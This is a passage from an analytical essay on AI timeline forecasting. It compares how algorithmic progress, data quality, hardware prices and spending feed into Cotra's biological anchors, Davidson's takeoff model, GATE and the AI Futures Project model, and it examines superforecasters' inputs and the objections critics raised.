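Suppose A and T both start at 100, so capability is 10,000 under either formula. If A rises to 10,000 while T stays at 100, capability rises to a million under the first formula and doesn't change under the second. The paper presents the second as an extreme case. Gundlach's results suggest a relationship between these two, because a few of the changes they tested helped at every scale.

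A developer with a small compute budget therefore gains much less from new algorithms than the headline rates imply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach's team estimates that a decade of algorithmic progress may have reduced the computation needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law gives over ten years.

### Better data counts as better algorithms

Most studies credit algorithms with any improvement that more compute or more data can't explain, so their estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from cleaner or better-chosen text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate these gains from those due to better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public training recipe and one public dataset, trained models with combinations of them, and compared scores on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP,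 better data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

Those two factors multiply to 44, but Patel and Han found that the 2025 recipe and dataset together improved efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. Measuring the gains separately and multiplying them would have overstated the combined gain about threefold.

The experiment also shows how much a gain from data depends on the test. The Pile, a 2020s collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than an older set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Much of the extra material probably didn't help because the tests used ordinary English prose. Tests of programming might well have ranked the datasets differently.

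Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text and would run short of text if developers filtered too strictly. If so, better data helps less as scale increases, whereas the transformer helps more. Filtering also selects from a fixed stock of human writing. Synthetic data written by AI models might add to that stock, but the experiment did not include it.

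Data and algorithms can also be hard to separate. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge discusses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning began to work well for language models partly because of new methods, but it also needed models that already succeeded often enough to learn from their successes. Millidge credits much of that initial ability to data.

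Algorithmic gains can also overlap with hardware gains. If engineers make training work in a number format with fewer bits, one forecaster may count the saving as cheaper hardware and another as a better algorithm. A forecast that multiplies both trends would then count the saving twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical 2026 blog post, suggests that this may explain part of a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithms improve about fourfold a year.

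The same post includes a rough check based on actual training costs. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computation to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a small public project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The post's guess is that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6. That leaves a factor of 100, or about 1.9 times a year, which the post attributes mostly to data. The split is guesswork, but the 600-fold total is hard to reconcile with a steady gain of 6 or 10 times a year for models of this size.

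### Cheaper copies and new abilities

Nanochat matched abilities that GPT-2 had reached seven years earlier. The computation needed to reproduce an old ability can fall much faster than the computation needed to reach a new one, because developers can learn from models that already have the old ability.

The clearest case is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can approximate the resulting model with less compute, but it doesn't let a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP build a better one. A forecast of the first transformative model therefore has to include the compute used to train the teacher.

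Prices for using AI models fall even faster, and they are a poor guide to training costs. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023, partly because of competition and more efficient serving. They also consider a slower case: if the underlying compute cost fell fourfold a year, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. As costs fall, today's AI abilities could spread through the economy even if the best models stopped improving.

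Progress at the frontier is slower than these prices suggest, but algorithms still contribute a lot. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate. On their capability scale, the best models gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, algorithmic progress would have added about 0.3 points a year, slightly more than half of that gain.

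### Reasoning models and computation at run time

According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run. A study that counts only the compute used in the initial run would attribute all of these gains to better algorithms, although OpenAI was also using more compute for the later training. Developers publish so little about that later compute that Epoch AI considers it impossible to estimate a reliable trend.

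These models also reason at length before answering, which takes extra computation every time somebody uses them. Epoch AI's review lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. In terms of effective compute, that gain counts as a tenfold saving, because the measure leaves out the computation used to run the model.

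In an invented example, a conventional model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and another 10²⁶ to answer its users' questions over its lifetime. A reasoning model does equally well after only 10²⁵ FLOP of training, but uses ten times as much computation per answer. The total rises from 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to about 10²⁷, so the service needs about five times as much computation despite a tenfold gain in training efficiency. For a system that transforms the economy by running as many copies, the computation needed for answers could matter more than the computation needed for training.

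Some algorithmic improvements can't sensibly be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. A model that accepts only text can't describe a photograph, however long its developer trains it. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, though it became very important for much larger ones. Cotra's model centres on the FLOP needed for transformative AI with 2020 methods. If transformative AI depends on improvements like these, that quantity may not be finite.

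## Models in which AI speeds up its own inputs

Feedback models use the amount of research being done to calculate how fast computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve, and they assume that AI does a growing share of that research. Cotra's halving times, by contrast, would stay the same even if AI were designing the chips and writing the training code.

Tom Davidson built the best-known of these models, the Full Takeoff Model, for his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. It estimates when AI could readily perform every cognitive task that people did for pay in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adopting the AI and could do so within a year of making it a priority. This standard is more demanding than Cotra's for a transformative model, and Davidson's simulations assume that meeting it takes ten times as much training compute.

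### What research buys

Three quantities multiply, as in Cotra's model:

effective compute of the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" is the efficiency of algorithms compared with those of 2020. Davidson fitted past data on research spending and progress to two power laws:

software = a × R^1.25

FLOP per dollar = b × R^5

R is the total research done so far in each field, and a and b are constants. The exponents are the returns to research. Each doubling of efficiency takes 74% more research than the one before it in software and 15% more in hardware, so both fields have diminishing returns.

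The yearly improvement in algorithms is the yearly growth factor of R raised to the same power. If software research hypothetically grew 2.4-fold a year, algorithms would improve by a factor of 2.4^1.25, or about 3, each year. Davidson expected research to grow much more slowly, at a continuous rate of about 25% a year even after investment took off, so algorithmic efficiency in his model doubles every 2.2 years.

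The exponent of 1.25 is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. It is the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in research, and Davidson followed Cotra in assuming that efficiency doubles every 2.5 years. If he had used the doubling time of 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues later found for language models, the same growth in research would have implied an exponent of about 4.5. He estimated that assuming faster efficiency growth would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

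Hardware responds slowly to increased spending because R is a running total. If spending on hardware research has been growing by 5% a year and starts growing by 17%, the total takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10% a year.

### What automation adds

Davidson's model treats research as a bundle of tasks, and extra work on one task only partly makes up for neglect of another. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, the people who did them move to the rest. Even if AI only matches their output per task, the work done each year rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x). If AI workers are so plentiful that the automated tasks cost almost nothing, the factor is 1/(1 − x)³ under Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks.

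| Share of tasks automated | Smallest speed-up | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

Research also needs things that neither people nor AI can replace, such as laboratory equipment and computing power for experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers, given no new equipment, would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

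The model also assumes that the world "wakes up" to AI's potential once AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, worth roughly $3 trillion a year. Spending on hardware research then grows by 17% a year instead of 4%, and the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. Worldwide spending on computation doubles about every three years.

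Once AI has taken over all the research, whether software progress can keep accelerating by itself depends on the returns. Suppose a company can run twice as many AI researchers whenever its algorithms become twice as efficient, and nothing else limits their work. With returns of 1.25, the next doubling in efficiency takes 1.74 times as much research, but there are twice as many researchers, so it takes 87% as long as the previous one. With returns below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Davidson thought a self-sustaining speedup was more likely than not. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) modelled this last stage in more detail.

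### The gap between 20% and 100%

How much AI helps depends on how early it becomes useful. Davidson's best guess was that training AI to perform all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods, and that 10³² FLOP would be enough for 20% of them, weighted by economic value. He called this difference of four orders of magnitude the effective FLOP gap.

The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, for a total of about 5 orders of magnitude (OOM). Comparing human brains suggests a narrower gap. A brain 10% larger is associated with about 5 more IQ points, so, extrapolating far beyond the data, a brain ten times larger would add about 120. A model ten times larger needs roughly 100 times the training compute, or 2 OOM. Cotra's horizon lengths suggest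 a gap of more than 5 OOM if short-horizon training is enough for a fifth of the tasks but not for the rest. Davidson considered anything from 1 to 8 OOM plausible.

The way office work is organised is another reason to expect a narrow gap. In his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson points out that the tasks in a job depend on one another, and that firms usually take decades to reorganise them around a new technology. If AI improves faster than that, a system that can do a fifth of a job may be little use until it can do nearly all of it.

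With the best-guess settings, crossing the gap takes about 12 years if AI does none of the research and about 5 years if it helps. The table compares the resulting dates with those from Cotra's model.

| Training FLOP for full automation, 2020 methods | Gap (OOM) | Cotra's model | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

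Davidson attributed about six years of the difference to AI's help and about two to faster growth in spending, while other changes reduced the difference. The comparison understates the difference because his dates are for the more demanding milestone.

Other versions of the model give slightly different dates. The median was 2043 in the report's Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws the inputs at random, and 2045 in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives 2040 for Davidson's settings. That version probably lets developers make up for a smaller training run by running the AI for longer on each task. Davidson found that this option makes the date about five years earlier.

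A wider gap brings full automation earlier if the final requirement stays the same, because weaker AI arrives sooner and starts helping sooner. But the model's code also uses the gap to set the requirements for automating less than 20% of tasks. This is unjustified, because a higher compute requirement for the hardest tasks is no reason to expect a lower one for the easiest. Raising the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP, while leaving the requirement for 20% unchanged, cuts the requirement for the first 5% by more than a factor of ten, and the world wakes up to AI's economic potential about two and a half years earlier.

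### What critics said

A reviewer of Davidson's draft thought the gap was probably the model's most important input, but found much of the evidence for it irrelevant. According to *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the gap should run from the easiest economically useful task for an AI to the hardest, so how fast AI goes from weak to strong play within one game is weak evidence of its size. The reviewer also objected to averaging estimates that are lower bounds. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 2 orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least 4, we should conclude that it is at least 4.

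The same review questions whether software and hardware simply multiply. It cites experiments in which the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew as the 0.18 power of compute. Between 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP, that growth adds a factor of about 150, which a fixed software multiplier would miss. The exponent of 0.39 that Gundlach's team later estimated would add a factor of nearly 50,000. Both figures are extrapolated a long way from small experiments, but they suggest that using a fixed multiplier made Davidson's dates too late.

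The reviewer expected faster progress than the model allows, because a new trick, such as having an AI reason step by step, might carry AI "over the finish line" within a few years. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, but the early ones' tenfold gain in effective compute covers only one of the four orders of magnitude in Davidson's gap.

Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* gives five arguments for later dates. One is that the model leaves out the quality of training data. Kannegieter accepts that synthetic data could help if it accurately reflects both individual facts and how common different things are in the world. Davidson replied that the review made "a lot of good points", and his report lists the omission of data among its limitations.

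He also conceded that the model does not calculate whether investment would be profitable. The jump in investment at 6% automation is an assumption, and AI companies might capture too little of the value they create to finance very large training runs. He worried less about delays in adopting AI, because the feedback loop runs mainly through the work of chip designers and AI researchers, who can use new systems without winning over regulators or wary customers. He defended the growth equations as the best available way to estimate progress from research spending, because they reproduce past trends when research grows at its past rate and predict faster progress when research grows faster.

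Davidson himself raised a historical objection to his model, in which AI crosses the human range at most paid work in under ten years. According to the report's current page at Coefficient Giving, AI took decades to get from amateur to champion level at chess, Go and draughts, which is a reason to be wary of such a short crossing time. One possible answer is that professional players of these games span a much narrower range of skill than all players do.

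The reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 and checking whether it predicted the following decade. Nobody seems to have run exactly that test, though Crox later reran the model with newer inputs.

### Letting investment respond to returns

Epoch AI, which had programmed Davidson's model, released its own in 2025. *GATE* (2025) keeps effective compute, the gap and diminishing returns to research. Its equation for algorithmic efficiency A is

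growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ,

where I is current research spending and θ is a constant. A positive β makes progress harder as algorithms improve, and a λ below 1 means that doubling the research effort less than doubles the speed. If spending grows steadily, A ends up growing λ/β times as fast, so this ratio plays the part of Davidson's 1.25. Hardware follows an equation of the same form. Both growth rates then shrink towards zero as efficiency approaches a physical or mathematical limit.

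*GATE* mainly adds a reason to invest, rather than assuming a jump in investment. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output among consumption, chips, research and other capital to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner also divides computation between training AI and running it. Running a model for longer can partly replace training. With one plausible setting, using 100 times as much computation per task has the same effect as using 10 times as much training compute.

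Chips in this model also cost more when buyers want many at once, which repairs a weakness in Cotra's separate trends for prices and budgets. The cost of enlarging the world's stock of computing power by a fraction x is proportional to

((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (aχ),

and Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With a = 1 and χ = 3, chosen here for illustration, growth of 50% a year makes each chip cost 1.6 times its normal price on average, and tripling the stock in a year makes it 4.3 times. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Better algorithms improve every chip already running, whereas better hardware helps only through new purchases.

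The model assumes a planner that no real economy has. By default, the planner knows exactly how much compute is needed for automation and counts benefits that no single company could collect. Optional settings add uncertainty and make the planner undervalue research, both of which reduce investment. According to the AI Futures Project, the model reaches full automation in 2034 with median settings.

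### Setting the requirement without the brain

Davidson and Epoch AI both kept Cotra's way of estimating the training requirement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that AI's past performance is now better evidence than comparisons with the brain. Its December 2025 model starts from the time horizon, a measure by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The forecasters guess what horizon would let AI replace a leading company's entire coding staff, a milestone they call the automated coder. They then extend METR's trend to estimate the effective compute required.

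In this model, the forecasters set yearly values in advance for growth in the company's computing power and human workforce. AI can't make chips cheaper or the economy richer, so it can speed up its own progress only through software. Researchers use labour and experiments to improve algorithms, and AI first takes over their coding, then their "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

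Building the model changed the group's forecast more than new evidence did. With median inputs, an earlier version put a slightly stronger milestone, the superhuman coder, in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two of the five years to a smaller speedup from AI before that milestone. The earlier version had overlooked diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software improved twice as fast indefinitely. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and counting experimental compute as an input added another. The rest came from revised estimates of other inputs, mostly about the time-horizon trend.

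The shape of the trend in horizons matters as much. The forecasters expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. With the inputs of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, the automated coder arrives in 2029 if growth becomes faster than exponential and in 2034 if it stays exponential.

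In 2026 the group added two other ways of setting the requirement, partly because nobody knows which time horizon amounts to an automated coder. One uses the speedup that AI gives programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers already worked twice as fast with AI, that the speedup minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that a 20-fold speedup would mark the automated coder. On these estimates, the speedup minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The starting speedup is uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put it at a factor of 4, while an experiment by METR found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low.

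The other method uses revenue, which has grown about tenfold at the leading AI company for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. The forecasters extend that relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company that had just automated its coding. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three methods, but he chose the inputs for each, so their agreement is modest support for that date. The revised forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

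### If research runs on computation

In the AI Futures model, more or better researchers can partly make up for scarce computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examined the case in which they can't. Their equation for algorithms has the same form as the one in *GATE*, but its only input is E, the computation that a developer spends on experiments:

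growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

The time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute. If E and C grow at the same rate, then in the long run

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute,

where γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute when algorithms stay the same. Compute therefore counts twice, once through larger training runs and once through better algorithms. With estimates of 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, ten times as much compute for both purposes makes the horizon nearly eight times longer.

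Any slowdown in compute growth slows the growth of METR's time horizon by the same proportion. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If compute growth fell from 0.7 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the doubling time would rise to about a year.

The formula requires γ to be constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share a training method. Log horizon rose roughly linearly with log compute over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes in both families. The line flattened somewhat at the top. If that flattening is real, slowdowns cause longer delays, such as seven years instead of two for week-long tasks.

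The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the period of slower growth.

These delays depend on the assumption that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, a million AI researchers would achieve no more than a thousand with the same chips, so a self-sustaining software speedup is impossible in the model. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such speedup begins. Adding human researchers to the model hardly changes the result. If labour has a weight of 0.67 and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth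 cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

AI researchers would make a bigger difference, because their number can grow with the efficiency of the algorithms they improve. Suppose their number grows in proportion to A while the stock of chips stays fixed. In the version of the equation that includes labour, progress then accelerates only if labour's weight multiplied by λ/β exceeds 1. For OpenAI, the estimated product is 0.67 × 0.95 = 0.64. With the same weight, Davidson's returns of 1.25 give only 0.84, though they easily exceed 1 if experiments need no scarce computation.

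This calculation includes the number of researchers but not their skill. AI with better research taste would learn more from each experiment, and so make more progress with the same chips. The AI Futures Project tried to estimate that effect in its December model. With median inputs and improvements in taste alone, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, however, each doubling took less time than the last.

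## Which assumptions move the date most

The worked example uses the formula T = D / g. It starts in 2025 with a gap D of 6.4 OOM, which closes at a rate g of 0.39 OOM a year, so the training run becomes affordable in about 2041. The table shows how many years the date moves when one input changes at a time, for this gap and for gaps of 2 OOM and 11.4 OOM. The 11.4 OOM gap is for the median of Cotra's long-horizon anchor.

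| Change | Gap of 2 OOM | Gap of 6.4 OOM | Gap of 11.4 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (years until affordable) | 5.1 | 16.4 | 29.1 |
| The requirement is ten times larger | +2.6 | +2.6 | +2.6 |
| The price of computation halves every 4.1 years, not 2.5 | +0.7 | +2.2 | +4.0 |
| The price of computation never falls | +2.3 | +7.3 | +12.9 |
| Spending doubles every 8.4 years, not 2 | +2.1 | +6.8 | +12.1 |
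| Algorithms improve 3 times a year, not 1.32 | −2.4 | −7.8 | −13.9 |

A tenfold larger compute requirement adds one order of magnitude (OOM) to the gap, which takes 2.6 years to close at 0.39 OOM a year, however wide the gap already was. Changing a rate alters the time needed for every OOM, so its effect grows in proportion to the gap. A large error about budget growth can move the date by only two years if transformative AI is 2 OOM away, but by twelve years if it is 11 OOM away.

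Two changes together can delay the date by more than the sum of their separate delays. In the middle column, slower price falls delay it by 2.2 years and slower spending growth by 6.8, but both together delay it by 11.5 years, because each has a larger effect when the other has already reduced g.

The ranking also depends on how much each assumption is changed. The slower rates in the table are superforecasters' estimates, and the faster algorithmic rate is close to what Ho and colleagues measured for language models. Compared with these changes, a single order of magnitude is a small change to the requirement. The effective horizon length alone spans nine orders of magnitude in Cotra's model, which would take 23 years to cover at the example's pace.

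### What the superforecasters' inputs do to the date

The formula leaves out Cotra's ceilings and her probability distribution, so it needs to be checked against the full model. The most informative check uses forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Three of the questions were similar to Cotra's inputs, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each. Hadshar converted their median answers into inputs for the model and did not change Cotra's requirements distribution.

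| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4 × 10¹⁷ (2020), 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2022) | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Halving time of the price (years) | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Doubling time of spending (years) | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Halving time of the requirement (years) | 2–3.5 | 1.6 |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Cotra about prices and budgets, and more optimistic about algorithms. Their ranges were wide: between the 5th and 95th percentiles, they expected the price to halve every 2.6 to 7.5 years, spending to double every 6.6 to 11 years, and the requirement to halve every 1.5 (approximately) to 3.4 years. Hadshar ran the model with the medians, then with all the favourable ends of these ranges and with all the unfavourable ends.

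| Inputs | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most favourable | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, least favourable | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Hadshar treats the last two rows as a 90% confidence interval for the median. The range between them probably covers more than 90%, because three inputs are less likely to be extreme at once than one is alone, unless they are correlated.

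Even the favourable row gives a later date than Cotra's best guess, and the median row is at the edge of the range she considered defensible. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, the latest median she found plausible was about 2090, with a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2100, and the earliest was about 2040, with a 90% chance by 2100. Her defensible range for the chance by 2036 was 2% to 45%.

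### Why the full model moves by forty years

With the tournament's inputs, the date the simple formula gives in the worked example moves from 2041 to about 2051. The full model's date moves four times as far, and Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress account for most of the difference.

Take the median of her medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and let algorithms improve at a steady rate until they have saved three orders of magnitude, then stop. With Cotra's inputs, the run becomes affordable in about 2045, just as algorithms reach the ceiling. With the superforecasters' inputs, the gap is 9.1 OOM. Algorithms close three of these in the first 16 years and can do no more. Prices and budgets have to close the other 6.1 at

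0.301 × (1/4.1 + 1/8.4) = 0.109 OOM a year,

which takes 56 years and puts the date at about 2081. That is a delay of 36 years, close to the 40 in the full model.

In the same calculation, the superforecasters' assumption about spending growth delays the date most. Replacing it with Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time brings the date forward by 24 years. Using her halving time for prices brings it forward by 17 years, and using her starting budget of $1 billion by 13. Hadshar likewise found that spending growth was the largest cause of the difference, and that the halving time for prices accounted for most of the rest.

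It also explains why slower algorithmic progress hardly changed the results when Hadshar tested it. Cotra had lengthened the halving times she found for narrow tasks, and the superforecasters had forecast progress on a narrow task, image recognition. As a check, Hadshar lengthened their halving time by a similar factor of 1.7, from 1.6 years to 2.7. Algorithms then reach a ceiling of three orders of magnitude after 27 years instead of 16, but both points come so long before 2081 that the date stays the same.

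### How much weight the tournament can bear

None of the questions matched Cotra's inputs exactly. The organisers asked about the retail price of a widely used processor, while Cotra meant the price a large company pays. The question also left out her allowance for chips designed specially for AI. The question on algorithms stopped at 2030, so Hadshar had to extend the answer to 2100.

Hadshar's 8.4-year doubling time for spending comes from joining the 2024 and 2050 forecasts with a single growth rate, but the forecasts imply faster growth before 2030 than after. The median forecast for the largest run rises from $35 million in 2024 to $100 million in 2030, which means doubling every four years. After 2030, the implied doubling time is about 13 years.

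The superforecasters thought transformative AI was much less likely than the 2090 date suggests. Cotra's model with their inputs gives a 35% chance by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median was 3.75%. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. They presumably rejected something else in the model, perhaps the requirements distribution or the step from affordable computation to economic growth. Their answers were also not fully consistent, since they gave a lower chance, 3%, of such growth by 2100.

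The superforecasters' record on AI since the tournament is poor. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI made on four benchmarks, while experts in the field gave 24.6%. The superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. These questions were about AI's capabilities rather than the cost of computation, but the results are a reason to treat the tournament's inputs as a test of the model rather than a rival forecast.

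At the median, the experts' inputs gave much the same results as the superforecasters'. At the favourable extreme, the experts' inputs gave a higher probability, 51% by 2050, and were the only tournament inputs to exceed the result from Cotra's own. The experts included specialists in pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change, because only five or six AI specialists had answered.

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model gives similar results, though it estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of from the brain. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar replaced the model's figures for spending and algorithmic progress with the superforecasters' and kept its hardware assumptions. The median moved from 2036 to 2065, and the chance of transformative AI by 2050 fell from 70% to 38%. Spending growth again mattered most, though algorithmic progress was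 a close second this time. Epoch AI had assumed that spending would grow 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' range was 6.4% to 11%. The importance of spending therefore doesn't depend on Cotra's anchors, though it does depend on comparing her assumptions, or Epoch AI's, with those of forecasters who expected budgets to barely grow.

### Two attempts at better inputs

*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* also gives Hadshar's own inputs. Although she worked with the institute that ran the tournament, she sided with Cotra on nearly everything except algorithms. She started from 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar and a largest run of $650 million, halfway between Cotra's conservative estimate and best guess. The price of compute then halves every 2.6 years, spending doubles every 3 years, and the compute requirement halves every 1.3 to 2.3 years.

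The result was a 53% chance by 2050, slightly above Cotra's. In the formula, with 1.8 years for algorithms, these inputs move the example date only about two years earlier. The better starting price moves it three years earlier and faster algorithms almost two, but slower growth in spending delays it by more than two. Hadshar did not adopt 53% as her forecast, mainly because she had not formed a view on the requirement.

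Marius Hobbhahn's changes had a much larger effect. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, his best-guess version has a median of about 2036, compared with 2052 for Cotra's inputs. He assumed the compute requirement halves every 1.3 to 1.6 years, because he thought the usual measurements missed industry-wide work on compilers, software libraries and specialised chips, and the help AI was starting to give researchers.

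But he also lowered the compute requirement. Cotra had assumed that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computing speed, and Hobbhahn assumed about a third of the brain's speed. He argued that people see little data, can't learn in parallel and have to run on very little energy, and that AI developers can escape these constraints. He also moved most of the weight he took from the genome and evolution anchors to anchors that require less compute, raising the lifetime anchor from 5% to 10%, the short-horizon anchor from 20% to 24% and the medium-horizon anchor from 30% to 35%.

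Lowering the computing speed by 1.5 orders of magnitude reduces the training compute required under the neural-network anchors by 2.7 orders of magnitude. In Cotra's method, a slower model also has proportionally fewer parameters and so needs less data, which means training compute varies as the speed to the power of 1 + 0.8, and 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7. In the worked example, this brings the date forward by 6.9 years, while his faster algorithms alone bring it forward by 3. Much of the shift to 2036 therefore comes from a different view of the brain, and should not be attributed to better algorithmic data.

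Hobbhahn's more aggressive version, with a tenth of the brain's speed and a halving time of 1 to 1.3 years, had a median of about 2032. His overall personal estimate at the time was later, about 2041, because he allowed for wars, pandemics and other disruptions that the model omits. He has since moved his estimate for artificial general intelligence to 2030 or earlier.

### Kokotajlo's objection: the requirement decides everything

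Daniel Kokotajlo thinks arguments about prices and budgets mostly overlook the more important question of how much compute transformative AI requires. Commenting on Hadshar's post, he wrote that keeping all of Cotra's other inputs and changing only the requirements distribution to one he found reasonable gave a median of about 2030. A more extreme distribution than Cotra's could push the date arbitrarily far into the future. The tournament had not asked about the requirement, so he regarded Hadshar's exercise as practice for the real problem.

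Hadshar agreed that the requirement was more subjective and mattered more, but replied that how much the other inputs matter depends on where one's distribution lies. She said they might be negligible for Kokotajlo, but they matter to anyone who accepts Cotra's distribution because they can move the median from 2050 to 2090.

The formula supports Hadshar on this. At the example's rates, a date of 2030 implies a gap of about two orders of magnitude, or a requirement near 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Using the superforecasters' growth rates for spending and prices instead would delay that date by 3.5 years, whereas the same change delays the date by 11.5 years under the example's original requirement.

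She may even have conceded too much, because the superforecasters also expected a far smaller starting budget, which accounts for part of the gap. Using all their inputs, including their faster algorithmic progress, lengthens the wait from 5 years to nearly 11. Another reader of the post similarly argued that the tournament's numbers would noticeably delay Kokotajlo's own forecast. Kokotajlo replied that the spending forecasts were too low to take seriously. He first wrote that even the most aggressive forecast had the largest run costing only $140 million in 2032, then corrected this to $250 million in 2030, which he said was still too low.

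Kokotajlo has the better case on the size of the uncertainty, though. The medians of Cotra's short- and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is 18 years in the example. No single change of rate in the table's middle column moves the date nearly as much. Even if algorithms improve threefold a year, seven orders of magnitude take more than nine years to close, which counts against Astral Codex Ten's view that differences between the horizons hardly matter beside the exponential effects of algorithmic progress. The blog makes a stronger case that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so dropping all but the middle one barely changes the model's estimates. The median is therefore fairly robust to the choice of weights, but the middle anchor could still be wrong.

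*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* offers a statistical argument that favours Kokotajlo. If someone multiplies five rough guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. The method fails when one guess may be wrong by many orders of magnitude, because care with the other four cannot make up for it. In Cotra's model, that guess is the compute requirement. The post considers estimating this requirement the hard part of the problem, and adds that Kokotajlo's later work replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of it.

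Replacing the distribution doesn't remove the difficulty, however. If a reasonable person can get 2030 or 2050 from the same spreadsheet by changing an input that nobody can measure, the date may depend more on intuition than on the model. Kokotajlo accepts that people tend to fit models to their intuitions and that his own intuitions play a central role, but says that working through Cotra's spreadsheet changed them. Researchers can at least check the rates against data every year.

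### Nostalgebraist's objection: it is all Moore's law

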